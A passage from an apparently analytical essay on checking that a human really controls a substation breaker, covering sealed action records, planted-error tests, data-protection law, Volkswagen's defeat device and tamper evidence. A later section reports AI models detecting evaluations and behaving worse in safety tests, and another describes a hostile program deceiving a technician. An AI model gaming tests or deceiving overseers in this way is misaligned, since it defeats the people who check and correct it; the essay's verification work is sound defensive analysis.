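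A factory with nobody on the floor is better evidence. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has reportedly run a plant that can build robots unsupervised for up to 30 days. If a machine there starts a new part after twenty days unsupervised, and nobody has sent it a command from elsewhere, the last human act was at least twenty days earlier. This would refute any claim that the machine needs a human step with *T* shorter than twenty days. The plant still depends on people to deliver materials and repair the machines.

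Switching stations are routinely unattended at night. Before fitting *K*, the owner claimed that a technician had to turn the hand switch inside the building. A single closing while the building was empty would disprove that claim, even if a remote operator had sent the command. If the owner instead counted the operator's click as the human step, the inspector would also need to know what the operator was doing at the time.

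A quiet period is much weaker evidence in the owner's favour. If the breaker stayed open for 30 unattended days, perhaps nothing tried to close it. Even if the conditions were typical, the rule of three, applied to time, gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*t* events a day after *t* days without one. Thirty quiet days are therefore consistent with an unattended closing every ten days, and lowering the bound to one a year would take about three quiet years.

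## Whether a person acted and whether that person decided

A withheld-action test can show that the station's breaker stays open until the knob of *K* turns, but not what will turn the knob next month. The wiring looks the same whether a hand or a motor turns the knob, so an inspector needs other evidence that a person turned it. She also has to ask whether that person was deciding anything.

### Machines that turn hand switches

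Machines that operate hand switches are sold commercially because operating a large breaker can set off an arc flash, an electrical explosion that burns anyone standing close. New Equipment Digest's *RSA-265B Remote Switch Actuator* describes a 25-pound device that clamps to the switchgear with magnets and lets a technician operate the breaker from up to 300 feet away. It can be removed quickly and requires no change to the equipment. Saunders (2019) reported in *RSA-97B actuator closes or trips MCCs from safe distance* that a similar model has an optional radio remote. Another maker, Remote Solutions, advertises in *Introducing* a tool launched in 2024 that pushes buttons wirelessly.

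The makers intend a technician to hold the remote, and an owner could argue that the technician performs the human step by pressing its button. But the inspector then has to trace a new command path from the button to the knob, including anything else that could send the same signal. It is simpler to declare that a hand must turn the knob. The owner would then have to protect the technician in some other way, perhaps by mounting *K* a few metres from the breaker, which lengthens the wiring between them and gives the inspector more to check. If staff do need the tool, the owner can lock it away and log each use.

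A personal key or a fingerprint reader adds less evidence than it seems to. Use of a key shows only that the key was present, and its holder may have lent it to someone else. A fingerprint reader sends an electrical signal, so the inspector must again check what else could produce it. Records that different people keep for different purposes are better evidence. If the door log, the technician's vehicle tracker and a phone call to the control centre all place him at the station at 14:03, the owner would have had to falsify all three to fake his presence. The inspector can also arrive unannounced and watch the next few closings, or ask for a camera that films the knob.

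### Sealed records of each action

Arms-control researchers worked on the same problem for armed drones, where the difference between human control and autonomy may be only a software setting. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argued that inspectors may be unable to confirm that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode, but could still confirm that a person controlled each use of force. The method comes from Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, and works as follows:

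1. The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, the commands, and a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls. Codes identify the operator and the responsible commander. Both people might carry these codes in physical keys, without which the weapon won't work.
2. The state keeps the part of this record that covers the choice of target and the command to fire. Nobody outside sees it at this stage.
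3. A computer calculates a hash of the record, which is a short code that depends on every bit of it.
4. A "glass box" on the console stores the hash with the time of the command. The name means that, unlike a black box, its hardware and software are open to everyone.
5. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon. This box also detects the shot and stores its time, along with a hash of the weapon's own data.
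6. Inspectors from an international body periodically collect the stored codes and check that the boxes work.
7. If somebody later questions an attack, the state hands over the record. The body calculates the hash again and compares it with the one it holds.

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a record of any length into 256 bits. Altering one bit of the video changes about half of those 256 bits. Finding a different record with the same hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts (roughly 10⁷⁷), more than any computer could make. The state therefore can't edit the record unnoticed, and the body learns nothing about the attack from the hash alone.

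*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) restates the scheme and adds detail about its use. The body would choose which attacks to examine at random or because they looked suspicious, and would wait until the records had lost their military value. Altmann thought this might take months, but not much longer than a year. Armed forces already record their remote attacks, so he expected the extra cost to be negligible.

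The switching station could use a simpler version. One box receives video from a camera above *K*, and the other senses the breaker's main contacts directly, without relying on the controller. Suppose the technician turns the knob at 14:03:07.20 and the contacts close at 14:03:07.27. His turn could have caused the closing, which would be impossible if the contacts had closed first. Staff may reasonably object to being filmed, but the camera needs to show only the knob and a pair of hands, and the owner keeps the video unless the inspector asks for it.

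The hash protects only records that exist, so the inspector also has to check that none is missing. Many breakers have a mechanical counter that advances with each operation. If the counter shows 412 closings since her last visit and she holds 409 codes, three closings have no record, and the owner has to explain them.

### What a staged record could hide

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the console calculated the hash, but not that the record was true to begin with. An owner could seat an employee at a console whose button does nothing and have a program send the real command a moment after each press. The video would show hands on the controls, the key codes would be valid, and the times would be in the right order. Gubrud and Altmann's comparison of times rules out a press that came too late to cause the shot, but it doesn't show that an earlier press caused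 it.

The inspector can expose this arrangement by choosing occasions on which to ask the employee not to press the button. If the breaker closes anyway, the press shown in the record was not needed to close it. The sealed record and the withheld-action test work best together, because the record covers every closing and the test checks whether the filmed action matters.

Software can also generate convincing video of hands on a knob, and the hash would seal it just as it seals a real recording. If the glass box displayed a random number within the camera's view, the owner couldn't reuse an old recording, but software that generated the video live could add the number. The inspector would therefore have to examine the camera and follow its cable to the box.

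Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and claim only that the evidence can be made hard to forge. Altmann adds that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and to develop and test the boxes. The scheme is promising but unfinished. For a breaker, it may be more useful as evidence of a real decision than its inventors suggest, because it preserves what the technician saw and how long he had to look at it.

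### Inferring a machine from its behaviour

An inspector without sealed records can look for behaviour that a person could not have produced. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes this for autonomous weapons. A drone that reacts far faster than a human could probably chose its target itself. Hundreds of drones that adapt together to events are unlikely to each have an operator, though drones following a fixed route can look similar. Investigators can also examine the flight logs and parts of crashed drones.

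A plant's logs support the same kind of inference. Suppose the owner has twelve stations, each with its own *K*, and two technicians on an eight-hour shift. The log for one shift shows 30 closings spread across the stations. A technician needs about 45 minutes for each closing, 35 to drive there and 10 to check the feeder. One technician can complete ten closings in a shift and two can complete 20, so at least ten of the 30 need another explanation. Other staff may have helped, the technicians may have skipped the checks and done several closings on one visit, or a machine may have turned the knobs.

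The delay between a request and the action can be just as revealing. If a dozen breakers closed within half a second of the scheduling program's request, no technician read the request first. A technician already holding the knob might have closed them, but he wouldn't have known what he was agreeing to.

A response too fast for a person points to a machine, but a slow response is not evidence of a person, because an owner who knows that the inspector checks response times can program a 40-second delay. Logs are therefore useful for catching careless owners, but they are weak evidence that an owner is hiding nothing.

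Kallenborn's argument from hardware applies only partly here. He writes that if a recovered drone seems unable to receive remote commands, that is strong evidence it operated autonomously. The equivalent at the station would be a hand switch whose wires are not connected to anything, which would prove that every past closing came from another source. He also treats the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomy. This is doubtful even for weapons, since he notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball guns. It does not help with breakers, because an ordinary relay can reclose one without any AI.

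### Signs that a person approves without deciding

Suppose the inspector is satisfied that a technician turns the knob *K* by hand every time. The scheduling program proposes each closing of the breaker on a panel beside the knob, and the technician reads the proposal and either turns the knob or refuses. The inspector wants to know whether the technician is really deciding or is only a nominal human step, so that the owner could replace him with a motor without changing when the breaker closes.

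The time a technician takes is the easiest thing to measure. If a proposal runs to 120 words and he reads 240 words a minute, he needs 30 seconds to read it, before he checks anything. A log in which half the closings follow within five seconds suggests that he isn't reading. But an experienced technician may know which two numbers matter and skip the rest, so the inspector should ask somebody from another company to do the check properly and time how long it takes.

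The auditor should then find out where the operator's information comes from. If the scheduling program generates the panel's "feeder clear" message, the operator is checking the program against itself. Gubrud and Altmann would require a commander to have enough information without relying on the machine's assessment, or even on its preprocessing of raw data. That is very strict, because almost every instrument processes its data somehow, but the principle is sound. At the station, the operator could check the panel against a separate voltage indicator and a phone call to the repair crew.

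Penalties for refusing rarely appear in a log, so the inspector has to read contracts and bonus schemes, find out what happened to people who refused, and interview staff without a manager present. Small burdens also matter, because tired people will approve if only a refusal requires a two-page explanation.

In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), the campaign group Article 36 lists similar questions for reviewing weapons, such as whether a commander can know enough about when and where force will occur and whether he can deactivate the system once it is running. The group acknowledges that its questions don't establish the point at which control becomes insufficient. The signs above don't establish it either, but they should prompt the inspector to look further.

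### Low refusal rates and planted errors

A refusal rate near zero is ambiguous evidence of whether a person is deciding. Suppose the technician received 1,000 proposals last year and refused two. If the program made only two bad proposals and he caught both, he made no mistakes. If it made 50, he approved at least 48 of them. The log would be the same in both cases, and nobody knows how many proposals were bad.

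The inspector can find out whether the technician is really deciding by planting wrong proposals among the ordinary ones. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. She plants ten over several weeks, with the disconnector open and padlocked so that a mistake harms nobody. One names a feeder that a crew is working on, and another relies on a reading from the previous day. Each contains an error that the technician could find with the information he has. He knows that such tests happen, but not when.

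If he catches none of the ten, the 95% upper bound on his rate of detection is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

If he catches all ten, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of about 74%. Ten trials are enough to tell an attentive technician from one who approves everything, but not to rank two attentive ones. The inspector should also count how many good proposals the technician refuses, since someone who refused half of all proposals at random would catch about half the planted errors.

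The owner must not know when the auditors will plant errors, or it could warn the technician. Even then, the test measures whether the technician is paying attention, not whether he is free to refuse. He may notice an error and approve it anyway because a delay would cost his manager money. The auditors should therefore plant some errors at times when refusing would be expensive.

Experiments on automation bias use the same method, and they suggest that training and experience offer only partial protection. In 2023, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the readers believed was an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the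 figures were 82% and about 46%.

A 2025 trial led by Ihsan Qazi tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who were already trained in AI. All of them worked through six written cases with advice from a language model, but half the doctors received advice that the researchers had deliberately made wrong in three cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 85% with sound advice and 73% with the flawed advice. Neither experiment involved breakers, and a technician who can look at a feeder may spot errors more easily than a doctor reading an ambiguous image. But both make it hard to accept an owner's assurance that qualified staff will notice when the program is wrong.

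### How data-protection law tests for a real decision

European law has for years dealt with decisions about people in which the human step is nominal. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. An inspector can use the tests that regulators and courts have developed for the word "solely", although the article doesn't cover breakers.

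European data-protection regulators advise that a firm can't avoid the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions by inventing a human role. Routinely applying the machine's output without influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article to Uber in April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the company had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them significant income. Uber called the decisions final, according to the law firm BDK Advokati. The company argued that people had reviewed the cases, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court found the reviews were only a symbolic act. OECD's *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated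 Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* (2026) reports a Dutch fine for suspensions between 2020 and 2022 without sufficient human oversight, but it is an AI-generated summary and so weak evidence on its own.

A harder case reached the Court of Justice of the EU in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German credit agency, SCHUFA, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a firm could avoid the article by having a person sign off on a machine's score.

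By this reasoning, the station's scheduling program makes the decision if its proposals nearly always determine what the technician does. This is a useful warning against assuming that whoever turns the knob made the decision. But the ruling gives no percentage for "nearly always", and its test has the same weakness as a low refusal rate. A careful technician who agrees with an excellent program 998 times in 1,000 would look like one who never reads the proposals. An inspector needs to tell these technicians apart. The court didn't need to make that kind of distinction because it was concerned with the machine's influence on the person who wanted a loan.

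The future of Article 22 has become less certain. The European Commission proposed to stop treating it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi, a digital-rights group, objected, and *The Digital Omnibus* (EDRi, 2026) reports that a compromise draft among member states dropped the change.

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The new rules came into force on 5 February 2026 and generally permit automated decisions with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if nobody takes it.

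The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, gives the most detailed test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It expects a trained person to review each decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, since it happens long before any particular decision. The firm should also keep a record of how the person was involved. The ICO was still consulting on the draft, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Its impact assessment, ICO (2026), cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

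The following table applies these tests to two people at the station. The first approves every proposal within two seconds. The second could cancel an automatic closing but isn't watching and has never cancelled one.

| Test | What has to be true | Approves everything unread | Has an unused veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| European regulators' advice | A competent person influences the result | Fails | Fails |
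| Court of Justice of the EU | The machine's output doesn't play the determining role | Fails | Fails |
| UK rule for the intelligence services | A person has an opportunity to intervene | Passes | Passes |
| ICO draft | A trained person reviews each case in time to change it | Fails | Fails |

The ICO draft is the best model for an inspector because it requires a review of every decision, which matches the rule that no human act may serve for two closings. However, she shouldn't copy one exception in it. If a person sets a simple rule in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the ICO treats that person as having made the decision and the machine as only applying it. That may be fair for payment cards, but an owner could describe automatic reclosing in the same terms, and an engineer's setting from years ago would then count as today's decision to close the breaker.

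### Persuading, paying or deceiving the required person

Even if the controls really require the technician and he decides with care, somebody can still persuade, bribe or deceive him. Bribery is a problem for the definitions used here because a bribed technician turns the knob himself, knows what he is doing and could have refused. Necessity, human origin and real decision all hold, even though he closes the breaker for a stranger's benefit.

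A deceived technician has not made a real decision, because he lacked the information he needed, but the usual signs won't reveal this. He may read the proposal for 40 seconds, call the number on the panel to confirm that the feeder is clear, and turn *K*. If a hostile program wrote the proposal and supplied the number, his log will still show a more careful check than most logs do. Planted errors don't measure this risk well either, because the inspector designs them to be discoverable, while a deceiver tries to avoid discovery.

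The human step still makes repeated misuse harder. Suppose that each time a program tries to talk somebody into a wrongful closing, there is a 1% chance that the person refuses and reports it. The program would get through 1,000 attempts undetected with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. For a single closing, its chance is 99%. The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent, which is wrong if the program has won over one technician who works every shift. Rotating staff helps with that, as does a second contact in series that another person has to operate, and a phone number for the repair crew that the technician gets from somewhere other than the panel.

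Sealed records preserve what the panel displayed, so an investigator could discover that the technician had been lied to, but only after the breaker had closed.

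## Concealment by the owner and changes after the inspection

If the switching station's owner wants the audit to succeed, a stray wire or a wrong setting is probably a mistake. But an owner who wants a bypass path can hide it from the inspector or build it after she leaves.

### Why software is the hard part

A motor added to a hand crank takes up space and needs a cable, but changing a setting doesn't alter how the equipment looks. Kallenborn makes this point about weapons, where autonomy may be "just a setting" on a system that people otherwise operate remotely. Inspectors of a nuclear programme can look for halls of centrifuges, but a drone has no comparable visible sign. At the station, a relay that is allowed to reclose the breaker can be the same model, in the same cabinet, as one that is not, with only one entry in a settings file being different.

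A facility with controls built for a person may still be able to operate without one. Gubrud accepts that a weapon with neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator is probably meant to act alone, but adds that a weapon with both may also be able to act alone. Similarly, a key switch and an operator's screen show only that a person can operate the station.

Kallenborn would check how armed forces use their weapons in the field instead of what their factories produce. This method suits drones, which armies use in large numbers and often lose to the enemy. It helps less with a breaker, because the first time the breaker closes without a person may be the event the human step was supposed to prevent.

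The owner can also show the inspector a program other than the one that controls the breaker. The simplest way is to hand over the wrong file. If the inspector reads the program directly from the controller, she relies on the controller's firmware, which could be altered to return the approved copy while running something else. Even if the copy is authentic, a second device further along the wire could send the close command, and comparing files would not reveal that device.

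### How Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-documented case of equipment that worked properly only during an inspection. Before selling a model in the United States, a carmaker must show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the model's exhaust stays within limits for pollutants, including nitrogen oxides (NOx). The California Air Resources Board (CARB) gives a separate approval. The standard tests took place in a laboratory, where the car drove on the rollers of a dynamometer and followed a published schedule of speeds.

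In a statement of facts agreed with the Department of Justice as part of its guilty plea, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel engine that met the new NOx limit and still attracted enough buyers. From 2006, its engineers developed software that recognised when a car was following the published test schedule. The emission controls worked well enough to pass during the test, but the software made them much less effective the rest of the time. Carmakers had to describe every device that adjusted the emission controls, and Volkswagen's employees left this software out.

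The study that uncovered the problem was commissioned to show European lawmakers that low-NOx diesel cars were feasible, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), West Virginia University's vehicle-emissions centre. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them over five routes in California. Two of the cars also went through the standard test on CARB's rollers. The limit was about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

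| Car | On the rollers | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with a urea system | 0.016 g/km, over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Another maker's car with a urea system | No laboratory test | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on a hilly route |

The car with the NOx trap therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as on the rollers. Thompson and colleagues had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. The engines were already warm on the road, which should have kept emissions down. Hills were a complication, since even the third car went far over the limit there. On a long motorway trip, the Volkswagen with the urea system stayed within the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed, so testers could have missed the problem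 if they had made only one easy drive.

Measurements of exhaust in ordinary driving, instead of on the published schedule, exposed the cars but did not reveal the cause. For more than a year after the study, Volkswagen's staff gave the regulators false explanations and offered repairs. The regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models, and on 19 August 2015 an employee defied instructions and told CARB that some cars controlled their emissions differently when run on rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception two weeks later. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* put the number of cars at about 482,000 and their emissions at up to 40 times the standard.

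Some engineers objected to the software in 2006 with their supervisors' support, but the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand decided to keep it. No employee told the regulators for almost nine more years. An inspector should give staff a protected way to contact her, but she can't count on anyone using it. She should also copy records early, because about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents as the admission approached.

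Regulators caught Volkswagen's larger engines by changing their test methods again. In March 2015, employees of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, assured CARB that the 3.0-litre cars did not have the same problem, and CARB approved the new models the next day. After the scandal broke, CARB told carmakers that it would begin enhanced testing of modern diesel cars. According to EPA's announcement, which ScienceBlog reposted, new procedures for detecting such software led to the discovery. The 3.0-litre cars changed mode one second after the standard test phases ended, so a longer test could catch the change. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives their emissions as up to nine times the standard.

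A controller at the station could recognise a withheld-action test because the disconnector is open, close commands arrive one after another and nobody turns the knob. Volkswagen's engineers came to rely on a similar clue, that nobody turns the steering wheel when a car is on rollers. The inspector should therefore vary the order and timing of the trials, let some of them run past their expected end, and keep measuring after the station returns to service.

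### When an AI model runs the plant

AI models can often tell a test from real use even if nobody programmed them to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that 12 models distinguished records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which six models behaved worse in a safety test than in roughly comparable real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. This may be because the models often misjudged what the test was measuring.

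If such a model ran the station's scheduling program, a trial might come out clean only because the model had detected it and sent no close command. The owner could be sincere and unaware of this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

The inspector has an easier task than that evaluator, because she doesn't need to know what the model would choose to do. She can disconnect the model, connect her own computer in its place, and send every command the connection allows. If the breaker stays open each time, it doesn't matter whether the model could have recognised the test. This works only if she has found all the model's connections, which is another reason to prefer a gap in the coil's wiring.

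### Four remedies and what owners would say against them

With the source code, a reviewer can look for any condition that switches the human step off. Manufacturers will reasonably object that the code is a trade secret and that a leaked copy would help attackers target the many other stations with the same relay. Reviewers could read the code at the manufacturer's premises, on a computer that prevents copying, but then they depend on the manufacturer to show them the right code. Gubrud notes a common belief that states would never allow such inspections of their weapons. He adds that even well-documented code is hard to read, and that someone may have obscured it on purpose.

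Reading the code also doesn't show what the owner has installed. A reviewer can rebuild the firmware and compare it bit for bit with the installed copy, as the Air Force does, but she needs the manufacturer's tools and an unaltered copy of the firmware from the device. She could read the memory chip directly with her own equipment, although that may destroy the controller, and some chips block it. A neater solution is to buy the same model from an ordinary distributor, load the approved program and settings, and have an electrician install it in place of the owner's. The owner would reasonably worry about who pays if the replacement fails and the data centre loses power. Unless something prevents it, an engineer could also load a different program the next day.

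Measuring at the actuator avoids much of this. The West Virginia instruments measured what came out of the exhaust, whatever the car's software was doing. At the station, the inspector could clip a sensor around the wire to the breaker's coil. The sensor detects the current's magnetic field and has no electrical connection to the circuit, so it can't close the breaker. She would add a sensor on the breaker's moving parts, because the owner could run a second wire to the coil, and the first sensor wouldn't detect the current in it. A third sensor would record each turn of *K*. She must own these instruments, and they need their own batteries, clocks and memory.

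The owner may object that the records reveal when the data centre draws power, and that any new networked device is a new way into the station. The inspector can meet the second objection by collecting the data in person. The sensors also record only what happens, so if the owner keeps a bypass path in reserve for one important night, they will not detect it before then. Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, polluted on ordinary journeys, so anyone who measured their emissions on the road had a good chance of noticing.

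Physical separation, with *K* in series or the disconnector open, doesn't require the inspector to trust code, compilers or test results. The owner again objects to the delay and cost of sending a person each time. For this breaker, separation with the inspector's own sensors is probably the best choice. But the hardware is also easy to alter, and how quickly somebody could alter it matters as much as whether it was in place during the visit.

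### Conversion time

Conversion time is how long the owner would need to replace the human step with a machine. It makes sense to count only the work that an inspector might notice, since the owner can take measurements, order parts and practise elsewhere. The figures below are illustrative guesses.

| Change | Preparation elsewhere | Work on the equipment | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
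| Turn off the setting that makes the controller check a key switch | None | 5 minutes, perhaps from a distance | One altered entry in a file |
| Fit jumper wires across both poles of *K* | 1 hour | 2 hours | Two short wires inside the cabinet |
| Fit a motor drive to the disconnector's crank | 6 weeks | 2 days, with the line out of service | A motor and a cable that anyone can see from the ground |

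An owner in a hurry will choose the fastest method, so only the shortest conversion time matters for each device. Wiring around *K* might take two hours, but a portable actuator like those sold for arc-flash protection might be turning *K*'s knob after ten minutes. A shroud that leaves room for a hand but not for a machine would block the actuator. The disconnector's two-day conversion time applies only while its blades are open, and drops to zero if staff leave them closed.

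Suppose the inspector comes once a year and announces her visit. The owner fits the jumper wires the afternoon after she leaves and takes them out the afternoon before she returns. The breaker can then close without a person on about 364 days of the year, yet it passes every inspection, and her report is correct about the day she was there.

Unannounced visits make this riskier for the owner. If the wires are in place on a fraction *f* of days and she makes *k* visits on random days, the chance that she never finds them is

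(1 − *f*)ᵏ.

Wires that stay in the cabinet all year would be there on the inspector's first visit. If the owner uses them on only one day in ten, she could make 12 random visits and still have about a 28% chance of never seeing them. If the owner keeps them in a drawer until they are needed, she won't find them in the cabinet however many times she visits beforehand.

An inspector can do better by finding out about a conversion before it is complete. If *C* is the conversion time and *D* is the delay before she learns that work has started, she has

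*C* − *D*

in which to act. She might call the grid company and ask it to open a breaker further upstream. With a camera that sends her one picture of the disconnector a day, *D* is at most a day and she has at least a day's warning of a motor drive. The same camera pointed at *K*'s cabinet would be useless, because the work could be over 22 hours before the next picture. An alarm on the cabinet door that reaches her within a minute would give her nearly two hours' notice of the jumper wires. For the software setting, even a one-minute alarm leaves four minutes, which is too short for most responses.

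An annual inspection does not reliably warn of any of the three. It is still more useful for the disconnector than for the setting, because fitting a motor drive would involve an outage that the data centre and the grid company would notice, while almost nobody would notice a changed entry in a file.

### What keeps a finding valid after the visit

Change control is the easiest way to keep a finding valid after the inspection. The owner agrees to record each change to the wiring, firmware or settings and to get approval before making it, much as NERC CIP already requires for some software. This catches an engineer who enables reclosing without thinking about the human step. It fails when the owner leaves a change out of the record or describes it falsely. According to the Department of Justice, Volkswagen added the steering-wheel check to cars already on the road during routine maintenance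 in about 2014, and its employees told regulators that the software update would improve the cars. An approver therefore has to examine the changed files rather than rely on the owner's description.

A tamper-evident seal makes it harder to open a cabinet without leaving a trace. The inspector might loop a numbered wire through the door, or coat a joint with glitter varnish and photograph the random pattern. On her next visit, she checks that the number or pattern is the same. Somebody with time and skill may be able to open a seal and restore it, or make a convincing copy. Honest repairs also break seals, so an owner can always claim that a repair broke this one. The seal protects only what is behind it, so someone could connect a wire to the coil's circuit outside the cabinet without breaking the seal. Even with a perfect seal, the inspector can't detect tampering until she checks it, so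 the seal needs an alarm or frequent visits to be useful against a two-hour conversion.

Firmware attestation lets a device report which program it has loaded. A protected chip in the controller holds a secret key and records a hash of the program at start-up. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed message containing both the number and the hash, so an old reply can't be reused. If the signature is valid and the hash matches that of the approved program, a genuine chip recorded that program. The inspector can repeat the check every hour without visiting.

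Older relays and controllers generally have no such chip. Even with one, the hash may not cover the settings, and a change to the program after start-up could go unnoticed until the next restart. The owner could also keep an approved controller on a shelf to answer her messages while a different one runs the breaker, so she would have to trace the wires from the controller that replies and seal them in place. Attestation also depends on the manufacturer having protected the key, and it can't detect a jumper wire across *K*.

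Continuous recording with the inspector's own sensors covers both hardware and software, because it compares each movement of the breaker with a turn of *K*. A sealed record of the technician's action could show who turned the knob. If the breaker closes and *K* hasn't turned, the inspector has proof of a bypass path, but only after the breaker has closed. A year without such a closing would put only an upper limit on how often it happens, as the 3/*n* bound does for trials. The owner can also defeat the sensors by cutting their power, moving them or feeding them false signals, and their batteries can fail on their own.

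These measures are stronger together. A seal on *K*'s cabinet protects the sensors inside, a door alarm alerts the inspector before the work is finished, and the recorder records the next closing if she arrives too late. She should decide in advance what cancels her finding, including a broken seal, an unapproved change or a gap in the recording. A gap is harmless only if it is shorter than the conversion time. If the knob has a shroud and rewiring takes two hours, she could ignore a ten-minute gap, but after a three-hour gap she would have to open the cabinet and check the wiring again.
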